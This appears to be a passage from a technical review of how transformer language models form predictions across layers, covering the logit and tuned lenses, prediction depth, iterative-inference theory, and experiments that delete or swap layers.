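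So the tuned lens can make a prediction look less settled than it is. It can also make one look more settled.

### Decodable is not the same as decided

Suppose that, for the text "She poured a cup of", an early layer encodes only the last two words, and later layers use the preceding context to determine the kind of drink. In the lens's training data, "tea" often followed "cup of", so the lens can give "tea" a high probability at that early layer and will often be right. But the model has not yet done the computation that leads it to predict "tea", and if an earlier sentence mentions a coffee machine, its final prediction may be different.

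*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the problem as one of regression. A fitted map uses the model's present state to give the best guess about where the model will end up, so it includes concepts that only later layers will compute. The reviewer would rather see the raw contents the residual stream currently holds. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* similarly warns that a trained lens may rely on features that merely predict which information will arrive later.

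Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that require a known intermediate step. They compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and with their own Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with their average first-order effect on present and later outputs. On one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared lower in its ranking at some layers, below the expected outputs.

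Across six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of the intermediate concepts than either of the other lenses, and on two sets it recovered almost none. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, which is what a lens trained on next-token predictions should output. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's direction for it.

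This is consistent with the correlation of 0.89, because Belrose and colleagues tested the directions to which the tuned lens is most sensitive, while Gurnee and colleagues tested directions for words that the model was using in its reasoning but would not output next. The tuned lens gets no training signal for those words. It is still the better choice for the narrower question of how early an affine map can predict the output, where the Jacobian lens did worst of the three. Barez and colleagues and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeat the objection that the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer, but both cite Gurnee and colleagues and add no separate evidence.

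An affine lens can also miss information that is present. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out, for example, that an attention sublayer may write information that points to the answer only after a later feed-forward sublayer transforms it. The tuned lens will largely miss that contribution.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to measure how much the lenses miss, using the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and simple prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Under the logit lens, correct answers never ranked first in layers 0 to 15, then emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24. Under the tuned lens, they emerged only two to five layers earlier. Billa also trained a small neural network as a nonlinear readout, and at layer 5 it found the right answer for 91% of the sequence prompts. Billa concludes that the model holds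 the answers in a nonlinear form long before a linear readout can decode them.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Billa trained the network on the correct answers rather than on Gemma's own outputs. On geography prompts the network reached 100% accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60% of them correctly. The network must have learned some of the geography itself, so it may have supplied the missing step on the other prompts too. The tuned lens avoids this particular problem because it is trained to match the model's own output distribution.

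### Averages and single tokens

The phrase "converge smoothly" describes curves averaged over the evaluation sample. These curves could be smooth even if predictions for individual tokens change suddenly, as they did for the ten tokens described earlier.

Belrose and colleagues show individual trajectories only as examples. One covers the opening words of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "It was the best of times", Pythia 12B's decoded predictions become very confident in early layers, which the researchers take as a sign of some memorization. Another covers the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and a third figure colours the words of the GPT-4 report's abstract by their prediction depth. The examples show that predictions for different tokens settle at very different depths, but not how the prediction for a typical token changes before it settles. Showing that would require the spread across tokens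 at each layer.

Belrose and colleagues also compared prediction depth with how late in training a model learns a question, which can be measured without a lens. For a set of multiple-choice questions, they recorded the training step after which Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing, and compared this with the prediction depth in the finished model. Under the tuned lens, answers to questions that the model learned later tended to settle at deeper layers on all eleven tasks for which they report results, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of the eleven tasks, and the logit lens's correlation was negative on two. Prediction depth under the tuned lens therefore reflects a real difference between easy and hard questions, but it doesn't show whether predictions settle gradually or suddenly.

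## What do the predictions look like before they settle?

Prediction depth is the layer after which the top token stops changing, so it doesn't show which tokens ranked first before that. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* examined these earlier top tokens in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues released for these models.

### Common words rank first in the early layers

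The researchers gave each model passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and recorded the top token at every layer. They grouped these tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, while tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent make up 35% to 40%.

In Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction after layer 1 was one of the ten most frequent tokens at more than 75% of positions, but that fell to about a third in the final output. The share of positions where the top prediction was outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens rose from about 10% to roughly 40%.

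Few of the early guesses lasted. When one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first after layer 1, a different token had replaced it by the final layer about 80% of the time. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent were almost always replaced. One of the top ten ranked first after layer 1 at 75% of positions, and about a fifth of those guesses matched the final choice, which is about 15% of all positions. So when the final choice was one of those ten tokens, it had already ranked first after layer 1 in a little under half of cases.

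The paper calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". In the early layers, attention has gathered little of the context, and the vector has not yet passed through the middle feed-forward sublayers, where earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge. With so little information, the best guess is a word that is common in text generally.

Counting only top tokens makes the change look larger than it is. Suppose the final output is nearly certain at every position and predicts "the" at 5% of them. The best prediction from a layer with no information about the text gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere. If "the" is the most frequent token, it ranks first at every position after that layer, compared with 5% of positions in the final output, even though its average probability is about 5% in both. The researchers found something similar in Pythia 6.9B, where the tuned lens gave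 common tokens about the same average probability in early layers as the final output did.

### Does the lens's training put them there?

The common words in the early predictions could also come from the lens. Frequent tokens contribute most to the KL loss used to train the tuned lens, so its translators might learn to decode those tokens well and the rest badly.

To test this, the researchers retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B and cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much weight as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 by frequency. "The" was the second most common top prediction in the early layers with both the original lens and the retrained one. Other tokens from the 101–1,000 group were the top prediction much less often. The researchers add that every layer's translator is trained with the same loss function, but common tokens dominate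 only in the early layers.

This makes the simplest version of the objection unlikely, but the test changed the weight of only one token and left the other nine at full weight. If common tokens have similar directions in the unembedding, training that raises the other nine would also raise "the". The matching average probabilities are even weaker evidence, because training pushes the lens towards them at every layer.

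The experiment also doesn't show how much of the early guess depends on the text. If the constant b(l) accounts for the tuned lens's advantage in Pythia's early layers, as it did in Anthropic's models, it may supply many of the common words. The result does support the claim that an affine map can decode little about the context from the first few layers.

The logit lens shows the opposite. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate its early-layer predictions, and the ten most frequent are a minority. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers properly. There are tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a decoder that picks almost at random will usually land on one. Reports that a model "starts with common words" should therefore name the lens used.

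### Function words, content words and facts

The same paper also measured the layer at which the model's final prediction first becomes the top-ranked token. For each part of speech, the researchers collected 100,000 passages per model and classified the word that the model predicted next. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top near layer 5 on average, while adjectives, verbs and nouns did so closer to layer 20. The order was similar when the researchers instead recorded the last time a token reached the top.

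The paper concludes that function words need less computation, but some of the difference would appear even if the early layers did no useful work on these words. A layer that always predicts "the" is right whenever the final output is "the". Measuring the last crossing doesn't remove this problem, because a constant guess that happens to be right never has to change. An early "the" also doesn't show that the prediction is finished, since about 80% of the common tokens that rank first after layer 1 are later replaced.

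Factual answers give a cleaner comparison because they seldom consist of the most common words. The researchers used questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly. One prompt was "The Statue of Liberty is located in", with the answer "New York City". For three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token became the top prediction near layer 27 on average, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12. We would expect this pattern if choosing the answer is the difficult part, since there is little left to work out after "New York".

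In Pythia 6.9B, single-token answers became the top prediction near layer 15, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25. The paper suggests that the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before it can start. But the gap between single-token and longer answers disappeared for wrong answers, which the researchers identified with the help of another language model, Gemini 2.5. Later tokens in those long answers still generally appeared at earlier layers than the first token, so the order within an answer is the more dependable result. The extra depth for long answers might have another cause, such as longer names being rarer.

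### Multiple choice: the options first, then the answer

On questions with a fixed set of answers, the early predictions follow a different pattern. The researchers gave the models four solved examples followed by a new question, from four tests that included MMLU (general knowledge, with options A to D) and SST (sentiment, with the options "positive" and "negative"). All the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the remaining layers reordered them.

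That second phase was unsteady. On MMLU, Pythia 6.9B's top option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment test, "positive" led on average until the last layer. GPT-2 XL had even stronger preferences for particular options.

The researchers checked the two phases with activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They took the vector at the answer position from a run on a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer in a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer.

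This test doesn't use a lens, so it is a useful check on the decoded predictions. Replacing the vector before the first layer changes little, because the vector then holds only the last token of the prompt. Replacing it after the last layer must produce a sentiment answer, because the model decodes nothing else. The output therefore has to switch at some depth, and the informative result is which depth. The researchers used the tuned lens to predict this depth as the first layer at which the valid options fill the top ranks. On average, the prediction matched the patching results well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B.

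In Llama 3 8B, patching showed the switch well before the layer that the lens predicted. In the middle layers, "neutral" was among the top two tokens for the sentiment question, although it was not an option. For MMLU, three of the four letters ranked in the top four, and sometimes one of the options appeared in lower case. The model seems to have narrowed its answer to the right kind of word, but the definition required an exact match. Patching also shows only which test the answer belongs to, not the depth at which the model chooses between "positive" and "negative".

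Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found that this final choice can be abrupt. They applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four tests, and ranked the four option letters against one another. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the letter the model would finally choose rose most in rank at layer 25 on all four tests. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its average rank went from 2.42 just before layer 25 to 1.01 at that layer. Accuracy was 26% before layer 25, about the same as guessing, and 87% after it.

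The standard deviation of the rank fell from 1.07 to 0.10, so the chosen letter was in first place by layer 25 for almost every question, and the jump here is not an effect of averaging. Llama 3.1 8B changed less sharply on the same test. The average rank of its chosen letter improved from 2.54 to 1.52 at layer 18 of 32, with a standard deviation of 0.81 afterwards. Its accuracy was 63% after the jump and 80% at the end, so many answers still changed later.

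Two things weaken the case for a fixed decision layer. First, the untrained readout may show a jump when the answer merely changes into a form that the unembedding can decode. Second, the size of the jump depends on how the options are labelled. On QASC, a science test, Qwen's accuracy with letter labels rose from 31% before the layer to 70% after it and 72% at the end. With Roman numerals, it rose more gradually, from 27% to 57% and then 77%.

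### When the top token settles, and the ones below it

On ordinary text, the layer at which a prediction settles varies. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) counted how often the top token settled at each layer on 10,000 examples from Wikipedia text. They called each such settling a saturation event. They studied a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia.

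| Top token settles | GPT-2 (24 layers) | WikiLM (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| In the first half of the layers | 12% | 35% |
| In the second half, before the last layer | 54% | 49% |
| Only at the last layer | 34% | 15% |

Predictions can settle at very different layers in two models given the same text. In GPT-2, 58% of the examples settled in the last three layers. In WikiLM, about a quarter settled in the first three layers and just over half in the last five, with few in between. Geva and colleagues decoded the vectors directly with the unembedding, without the normalization step. In GPT-2, this could change which token ranks first at a given layer, so the percentages for that model are approximate.

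After the top token settles, later layers continue to reorder the tokens below it. Lioubashevski and colleagues found a modest tendency in GPT-2 XL for these tokens to settle in order of rank. They compared every pair of ranks that settled at a given position, counting ties as failures. On average, about 59% of pairs were in the expected order, against 54% in the untrained model. They also found the tendency in an image classifier and, for the first three ranks, in a speech recognition model.

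The study included only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers. If the top token settles as late in GPT-2 XL as in the 24-layer GPT-2, the study excluded almost two thirds of all positions.

Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the order as a series of separate tasks, in which the model first determines the top token, then the second, and so on. They argue that such sharp transitions are evidence against the view that layers refine a prediction gradually. To support this, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a layer's vector which rank the model was "working on". It was right 91% of the time, when chance was 20%. However, a classifier trained on vectors from the untrained model reached 86%, when chance was 33%, so high accuracy does not require anything the model learned.

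Their second piece of evidence is an intervention. They chose two positions with the same final top token, which settled at least ten layers earlier at one position than at the other. They then copied the vector from the early-settling position into the run at the late-settling one. The top token often settled immediately at the second position if the vector came from the settling layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

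Much of this switch-like result follows from how the vectors were chosen. A vector from the settling layer or later already decodes to the token that both positions end with, whereas one from just before it does not. The experiment shows that the later layers usually leave such a token in place, even at a position where the model would normally have settled much later. It doesn't show that the vector contains a separate signal to move on to the second rank.

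The computation that determines the lower-ranked tokens seems to affect the quality of the prediction. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. However, positions where the second token settles early may just be easier to predict.

### Settling depth as a measure of difficulty

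If hard predictions take more layers, prediction depth should indicate how difficult an example is. Belrose and colleagues found support for this in Pythia 12B, where examples with greater prediction depth tended to have answers that became fixed later in training. The correlation was strongest for PiQA, a test of physical common sense, and weakest for RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

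Both measures of difficulty depend on when the model's answer stopped changing, not on whether it was right. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, Pythia 12B was right only 21% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but the correlation between the two measures was still 0.50.

A prediction can also be right early and still take many layers to settle. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. When that document was in the middle, the correct token first reached the top rank at about the same layer as when the document was elsewhere, but it took many more layers to settle. The model was also least accurate with the document in the middle. These results come from the logit lens, and Kongmanee describes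 them as preliminary, but they suggest that the number of layers between first reaching the top rank and settling is worth recording alongside prediction depth.

For models that write out long chains of reasoning, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* proposes the share of late-settling tokens as a measure of effort. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if its whole predicted distribution comes close to the final one only in the last part of the network. According to Hu, a higher share went with higher accuracy in the models tested. In Kongmanee's experiment, however, late settling went with worse answers. Late settling may mean that the model is making good use of its layers or that it has difficulty predicting the token, and depth alone can't distinguish the two.

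### Can the top token change often while KL falls smoothly?

Predictions can move steadily toward the final output while the top token stays the same, and we should expect this in the early layers. Suppose the final output gives "tea" a probability of almost 1, and five successive layers give it 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The KL divergence to the final output then falls by one bit per layer, from 4.3 bits to 3.3, 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3. If "the" is the top token in the first three layers, with a probability of 25%, the top token doesn't change until "tea" overtakes it at the fourth.

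The high replacement rate in Pythia's first layer mainly reflects how uncertain the early predictions are, so it isn't evidence of sudden change either. If a layer gives its top token a probability of 20% and the final outputs are nearly certain, that probability implies that a different token will replace it about 80% of the time.

Closer to the output, the two measures constrain each other. In the first example, with final probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a layer can fail to rank "tea" first only if its KL divergence is at least 0.21 bits. The divergence reaches that minimum when the layer gives "tea" and "coffee" 0.45 each, so that they tie for first place. If the final probabilities were 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, a layer could rank another token first with a divergence of less than 0.001 bits.

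This limits the possible explanations for Hu's finding that the top token settles late while mean KL falls gradually. If the top token changes in the last few layers, either another token has nearly the same probability in the final output, or the prediction just before the change is still far from the final output. Some of Hu's other measurements fit the first explanation. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the probability became concentrated on fewer tokens around the middle of the network, well before the top token settled. That would leave only a few tokens likely to become the top token near the end. But those few tokens may not have similar probabilities, since a layer can also put most of its probability on a single wrong token. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the KL divergence at each position just before its top token changes for the last time.

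The multiple-choice results show how an abrupt change would affect the curve. If one layer gives each of four letters a probability of 25% and the next gives almost all of it to the final answer, the divergence falls by about 2 bits in one step. When the prediction changes at the same layer for nearly every question, as in Qwen3-4B, the drop remains visible in the average over questions. On ordinary text, the top token settles at many different depths, so an average could hide many such drops. The mean KL can therefore be smooth even if the top token is replaced often, and its smoothness doesn't show whether those replacements were gradual.

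## Why would layers improve a prediction step by step?

Training rewards a language model only for its final output, so it isn't obvious why the decoded predictions should improve from layer to layer. The usual explanation is iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small correction to an estimate already in the residual stream. Researchers first developed the idea for residual networks that classify images (ResNets), whose blocks use the same update as a transformer layer, h + F(h).

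### Refining one estimate

Removing or reordering most blocks of a trained ResNet does little damage, which is hard to explain if every block builds a new kind of feature from the previous block's features. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks in a group work on the same features, with the first block giving a rough estimate and the rest refining it. In their account, the kind of feature changes only between groups, where the network changes the dimensions of its internal representation.

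They turned this into a testable condition. If a(k) is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it converges to, then a(k) − A should average zero over many images. A block's estimate can be wrong for any one image, but the errors should cancel out across images. The updates must therefore also average zero.

In a 50-layer ResNet, the average error over 5,000 images was close to zero in the first three of the four groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last group's estimates were too low on average.

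Transformers need not meet this condition, since their later layers can add roughly the same vector to every text.

### The first-order argument

In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues defined a block as performing iterative inference if its update moves the vector in a direction that lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues pointed out that their derivation works for any network with residual connections.

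Let L(h) be the loss from decoding the vector h directly with the model's final classifier. In a language model, this is the negative log-probability that the logit lens gives to the actual next token. For a small update F(h), a Taylor expansion gives

L(h + F(h)) = L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h) + terms of order F².

The gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot product is negative if the update points more against the gradient than along it. Repeating the expansion for every layer from l onward gives

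L(final) ≈ L(h(l)) + Σ F(h(j)) · ∇L(h(j)),

where the sum runs over those layers. Training lowers the left-hand side. The layers from l onward can't change L(h(l)), so to first order they can lower the final loss only by making the sum more negative. An update contributes to this by pointing against the gradient at its own layer.

No layer computes this gradient, because it depends on the next word, which the model hasn't seen. Training can only produce updates that point the right way on average.

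The approximation also fails for large updates. Suppose h is a single number, currently 1, and the loss is h², so the gradient is 2. An update of −0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2 according to the approximation, and by 0.19 in fact. An update of −2.5 should lower it by 5 according to the approximation, but it overshoots the minimum and raises the loss from 1 to 2.25.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four ResNets trained to classify small colour images. The cosine between update and gradient, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions, was negative on average at every block and most negative in the higher ones. The higher blocks also made small updates, as the first-order approximation requires. In two of the networks, however, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to, so the first-order argument barely applies there. On test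 images, the loss rose after the last block, so not every step was an improvement.

### A weak but consistent tendency in Pythia

Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. At each of the model's 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

A cosine of −0.05 is small, but it is much further from zero than chance would produce for vectors this long. Each vector covers a text of 2,048 tokens with 4,096 entries per token, or 8,388,608 entries in total. The cosine between two random vectors of that length has a standard deviation of 1/√8,388,608, or about 0.00035, so −0.05 is about 145 standard deviations below zero. Only 5% of random pairs should have a cosine below −0.0006, and Belrose and colleagues got the same figure by simulation.

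That comparison is somewhat generous, because it assumes that updates spread evenly over all directions. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) found that real updates are concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. If updates and gradients varied in only ten directions per token, 5% of random pairs would have cosines below −0.011. The consistent sign is harder to attribute to chance, since unrelated vectors would give positive cosines as often as negative ones.

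Even so, most of each update remains unexplained. At a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. If 32 updates of length 1 all had this cosine with a gradient of fixed direction, together they would move the vector 1.6 units against the gradient. If their sideways parts were at right angles to one another, they would also move it about 5.6 units sideways. The updates can therefore have a small average tendency to lower the loss while moving the vector much further in other directions.

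The cosine is low partly because the gradient depends on which word comes next. In the three-word example, layer 3 gave tea, coffee and water probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the final output gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The quickest way to lower the KL divergence is to raise the score of "tea" and lower that of "coffee" by the same amount. Suppose a layer does this at ten such positions, where the next word is "tea" seven times, "coffee" twice and "water" once. The update points against the gradient when "tea" follows and along it when another word does. Over all ten positions, the cosine between the change in scores and the gradient is only −0.20, even though there is no better direction without information about the next word.

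Some of the sideways movement may also help predictions at later positions, which read each vector through attention. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore splits the training gradient into a part from the current position's loss and a part from the losses at later positions. The derivation above counts only the loss from decoding the vector itself, so an update that stores information for a later word would look like sideways movement.

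The size of a movement is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* approximated each layer's update with a function that treats every token separately. The approximation pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the full update, leaving a small remainder. Yet the size of that remainder correlated strongly with the change in the output in four Pythia models (0.80 to 0.91), and less so in DistilGPT-2 (0.32).

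### Weight decay and rotated coordinates

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave a second reason for gradual change besides residual connections. Developers usually train transformers with weight decay, which acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the network has to add 1 to some entry of the vector, and a layer can add any amount by setting one weight to that amount. If one layer adds the full amount, the penalty is 1. Spreading the change over ten layers that add 0.1 each reduces the penalty to 10 · 0.1² = 0.1.

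This advantage disappears if the added amount is the product of two weights, and a feed-forward sublayer multiplies by two matrices. Ignoring the nonlinear function between them, a layer can add 0.1 with two weights of √0.1, or about 0.32 each. Their squares sum to 0.2 per layer, or 2 over ten layers, the same total as for a single layer that adds 1 with two weights of 1. Weight decay alone therefore gives a weaker reason for small steps than the simple sum suggests.

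Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, derived a formal version for ResNets with two matrices per block. If the weights and vectors stay within fixed bounds, the weight penalty limits the total squared length of the updates. For a given start and end, that total is smallest when the vector moves in a straight line in equal steps. But the penalty sets only an upper limit, so the network with the smallest weights may not have the straightest path. In their experiments, paths tended to be straighter in ResNets than in networks without residual connections.

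Nostalgebraist was not fully convinced by the weight-decay explanation either, because it doesn't account for the abrupt change in GPT-2's decoded prediction after the first layer.

The logit lens would fail even on a network that converges smoothly if the network rotated its vectors differently at every layer, as in nostalgebraist's counterexample. The tuned lens could still recover the predictions, because its matrix A(l) can undo each layer's fixed rotation.

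Such rotations would be awkward for a residual network to learn, though. A random rotation in thousands of dimensions turns almost any vector by about 90 degrees, so the update must be about 1.41 times as long as the vector. Updates that large also violate the small-update condition, so the first-order argument would not apply to the rotated network, even though its predictions are just as good.

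### Unequal steps and curved paths

The first-order argument does not require equal steps, or even improvement at every layer. A model with decoded losses of 5, 4, 3 and 2 at successive layers has the same final loss as one with losses of 5, 5, 6 and 2.

Residual connections and a weight penalty can favour unequal steps. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) studies "leaky" ResNets, in which each layer also shrinks the vector it receives, in the limit of infinitely many layers. At any weights where training can settle, the learned part of an input's update is a weighted sum of the directions that would lower the loss for each training input. Training inputs whose activations are more similar to that input's get more weight. This links updates to gradients without assuming that the updates are small.

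In Jacot and Kaiser's networks, the path is still uneven when the network is effectively very deep, and it can include a large detour. The vectors jump into a low-dimensional space, where smaller weights can preserve them, then change slowly across most of the layers and jump again to reach the output. These networks have no attention or normalization, so the result may not carry over to language models.

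Measurements on language models show a similar pattern. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first and last layers of Pythia 410M turn the vector by close to 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers make smaller, fairly even turns of roughly 26 degrees each. Turns along a straight path can't total more than 180 degrees, and seven turns of 26 degrees already exceed that. The model has 24 layers, so the path must bend.

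Successive updates were also only weakly correlated, which is consistent with the alignment with the gradient. If two updates each have a cosine of −0.05 with the same gradient, that shared component adds only 0.0025 to the cosine between them.

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested for straight paths without decoding the vectors. In six models, they recorded the vector at the last position of each of 1,024 text passages after every layer. At each layer, they counted what they call a passage's competitors, which are other passages' final vectors that are closer to its current vector than its own final vector is.

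A vector moving in a straight line to its final vector can lose competitors, meaning alternatives that are closer to it than its final vector is, but it can never gain any. For each alternative, the points at least as close to the final vector lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a straight line that ends on that side can't leave it after entering. When the researchers measured closeness by direction, new competitors appeared even at depths where the average number was falling, so those paths were not straight. When they used ordinary distance, few new competitors appeared until near the end.

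How gradual the process looks also depends on the measure. In the intermediate layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the vector's direction moved closer to that of the final vector while the distance between them hardly changed. A small change in direction can also remove many competitors. If the alternatives pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a current vector with a cosine of 0.01 to its own final vector would have about 267 competitors out of 1,023. At a cosine of 0.05, it would have fewer than one on average. Real final vectors are not spread this evenly, and in five of the six models the assumption of random directions gave the worst predictions of the number of competitors.

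### Correcting errors or averaging them

A smooth curve could appear even if layers don't correct one another. Liu and colleagues argue that most layers instead act like an ensemble: each makes a noisy estimate of the whole change from input to output, and the errors partly cancel when the estimates are added up. The decoded prediction would still approach the final one as more estimates were added, even if no layer responded to earlier mistakes.

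To distinguish the two accounts, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a deeper one. When every layer of the deeper network had the same weights, its vectors changed smoothly, and the part of the small networks' loss due to limited depth eventually fell about in proportion to 1/depth³. When its layers had independent weights, that part fell in proportion to 1/depth, as expected from averaging. For language models, a fit to about 200 results from the Chinchilla scaling study gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to the 1 expected from averaging than to 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same scaling.

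Other evidence favours correction. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, cites earlier work on self-repair, in which later layers compensate for errors in earlier ones. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated layers in trained models without changing their weights and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. Averaging gives little reason to expect these gains, because a layer that runs twice on nearly the same vector should make nearly the same error twice. But repetition doesn't always help. When Jastrzębski and colleagues made blocks of a ResNet share weights during training, the vectors grew out of control and the network overfitted.

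The clearest theoretical case for step-by-step correction comes from looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that when a model must infer a linear rule from example pairs of inputs and outputs, the best solution performs a form of gradient descent. The model can calculate the error on the examples from its input, which it cannot do for the next-word loss. The paper proposes testing whether trained models also perform gradient descent by comparing the prediction after each loop with the result of each gradient step.

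Both accounts may be right about different parts of a model. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group. They gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name, and restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring vectors in two groups of layers helped recover the answer "Seattle". The earlier group combined the tokens of the name, and the later group used the result at the word "downtown". This is close to Greff and colleagues' original account, except that a transformer's vectors keep the same number of dimensions, so nothing in the architecture marks where one group ends.

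## What happens when layers are skipped, deleted or swapped?

If layers average out or correct one another's errors, removing a single layer should usually do little harm. Researchers test this by removing layers from a trained model and comparing its output with the original model's. Most of these tests need no readout, so they avoid the distortions of the logit lens and the tuned lens.

### Deleting one layer

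Deleting a residual layer means replacing h + F(h) with h, so the next layer receives the vector unchanged. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) did this to an image classifier with 54 residual blocks, without retraining it. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference unless the block reduced the image's resolution, and even then the damage was modest. In VGG, a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

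Veit and colleagues explain the difference by writing out the network as a sum. With two blocks, the output is

h + F1(h) + F2( h + F1(h) ),

so the input can reach the output through both blocks, either one or neither. Each further block doubles the number of paths, and deleting one halves it, whereas VGG has only one path to lose. They compare the paths to an ensemble, whose accuracy falls gradually as it loses members. The classifier's error did rise gradually as they deleted more blocks or shuffled their order. With ten blocks gone, only one path in 1,024 was left, but the error was still only about 20%.

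Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on a language model, deleting each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other raised perplexity by an amount they call nearly imperceptible.

The last layer matters more in some models. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity on books from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only that layer's feed-forward sublayer caused most of the increase (12.35), while deleting only its attention sublayer had almost no effect (7.65). The paper suggests that this feed-forward sublayer works as part of the decoder, together with the unembedding.

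### Swapping neighbouring layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. On a million tokens of text, the edited models' top-1 predictions matched those of the unedited models 72% to 95% of the time, whether or not the predictions were correct.

Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model tested. The output probability spread over many tokens instead of collapsing onto one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and turns the token's vector into the form that the other layers use. This fits the jump that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

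Swapping two layers in the middle of the network did less damage than deleting one. We would expect this if each layer's update depends only weakly on the one before. Suppose the vector is a single number, currently 1. One layer adds 0.1, and the next adds 10% of whatever it receives. The result is 1.21 in the normal order and 1.20 in the reverse order, but only 1.10 if either layer is missing.

### Four proposed stages

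The damage varied with depth, which led Lad and colleagues to propose that models work in four stages:

1. Detokenization. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens, and one part of the attention sublayer in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B links the last token of a word to its first.
2. Feature engineering. The next layers work out what the words mean in context. A simple classifier that judges whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences works best on vectors from the middle layers.
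3. Prediction ensembling. From about the middle onward, many neurons in the feed-forward sublayers each raise the scores of particular tokens. These "prediction neurons" are most common at about 85% of the model's depth.
4. Residual sharpening. In the last layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons, and the output concentrates on fewer tokens.

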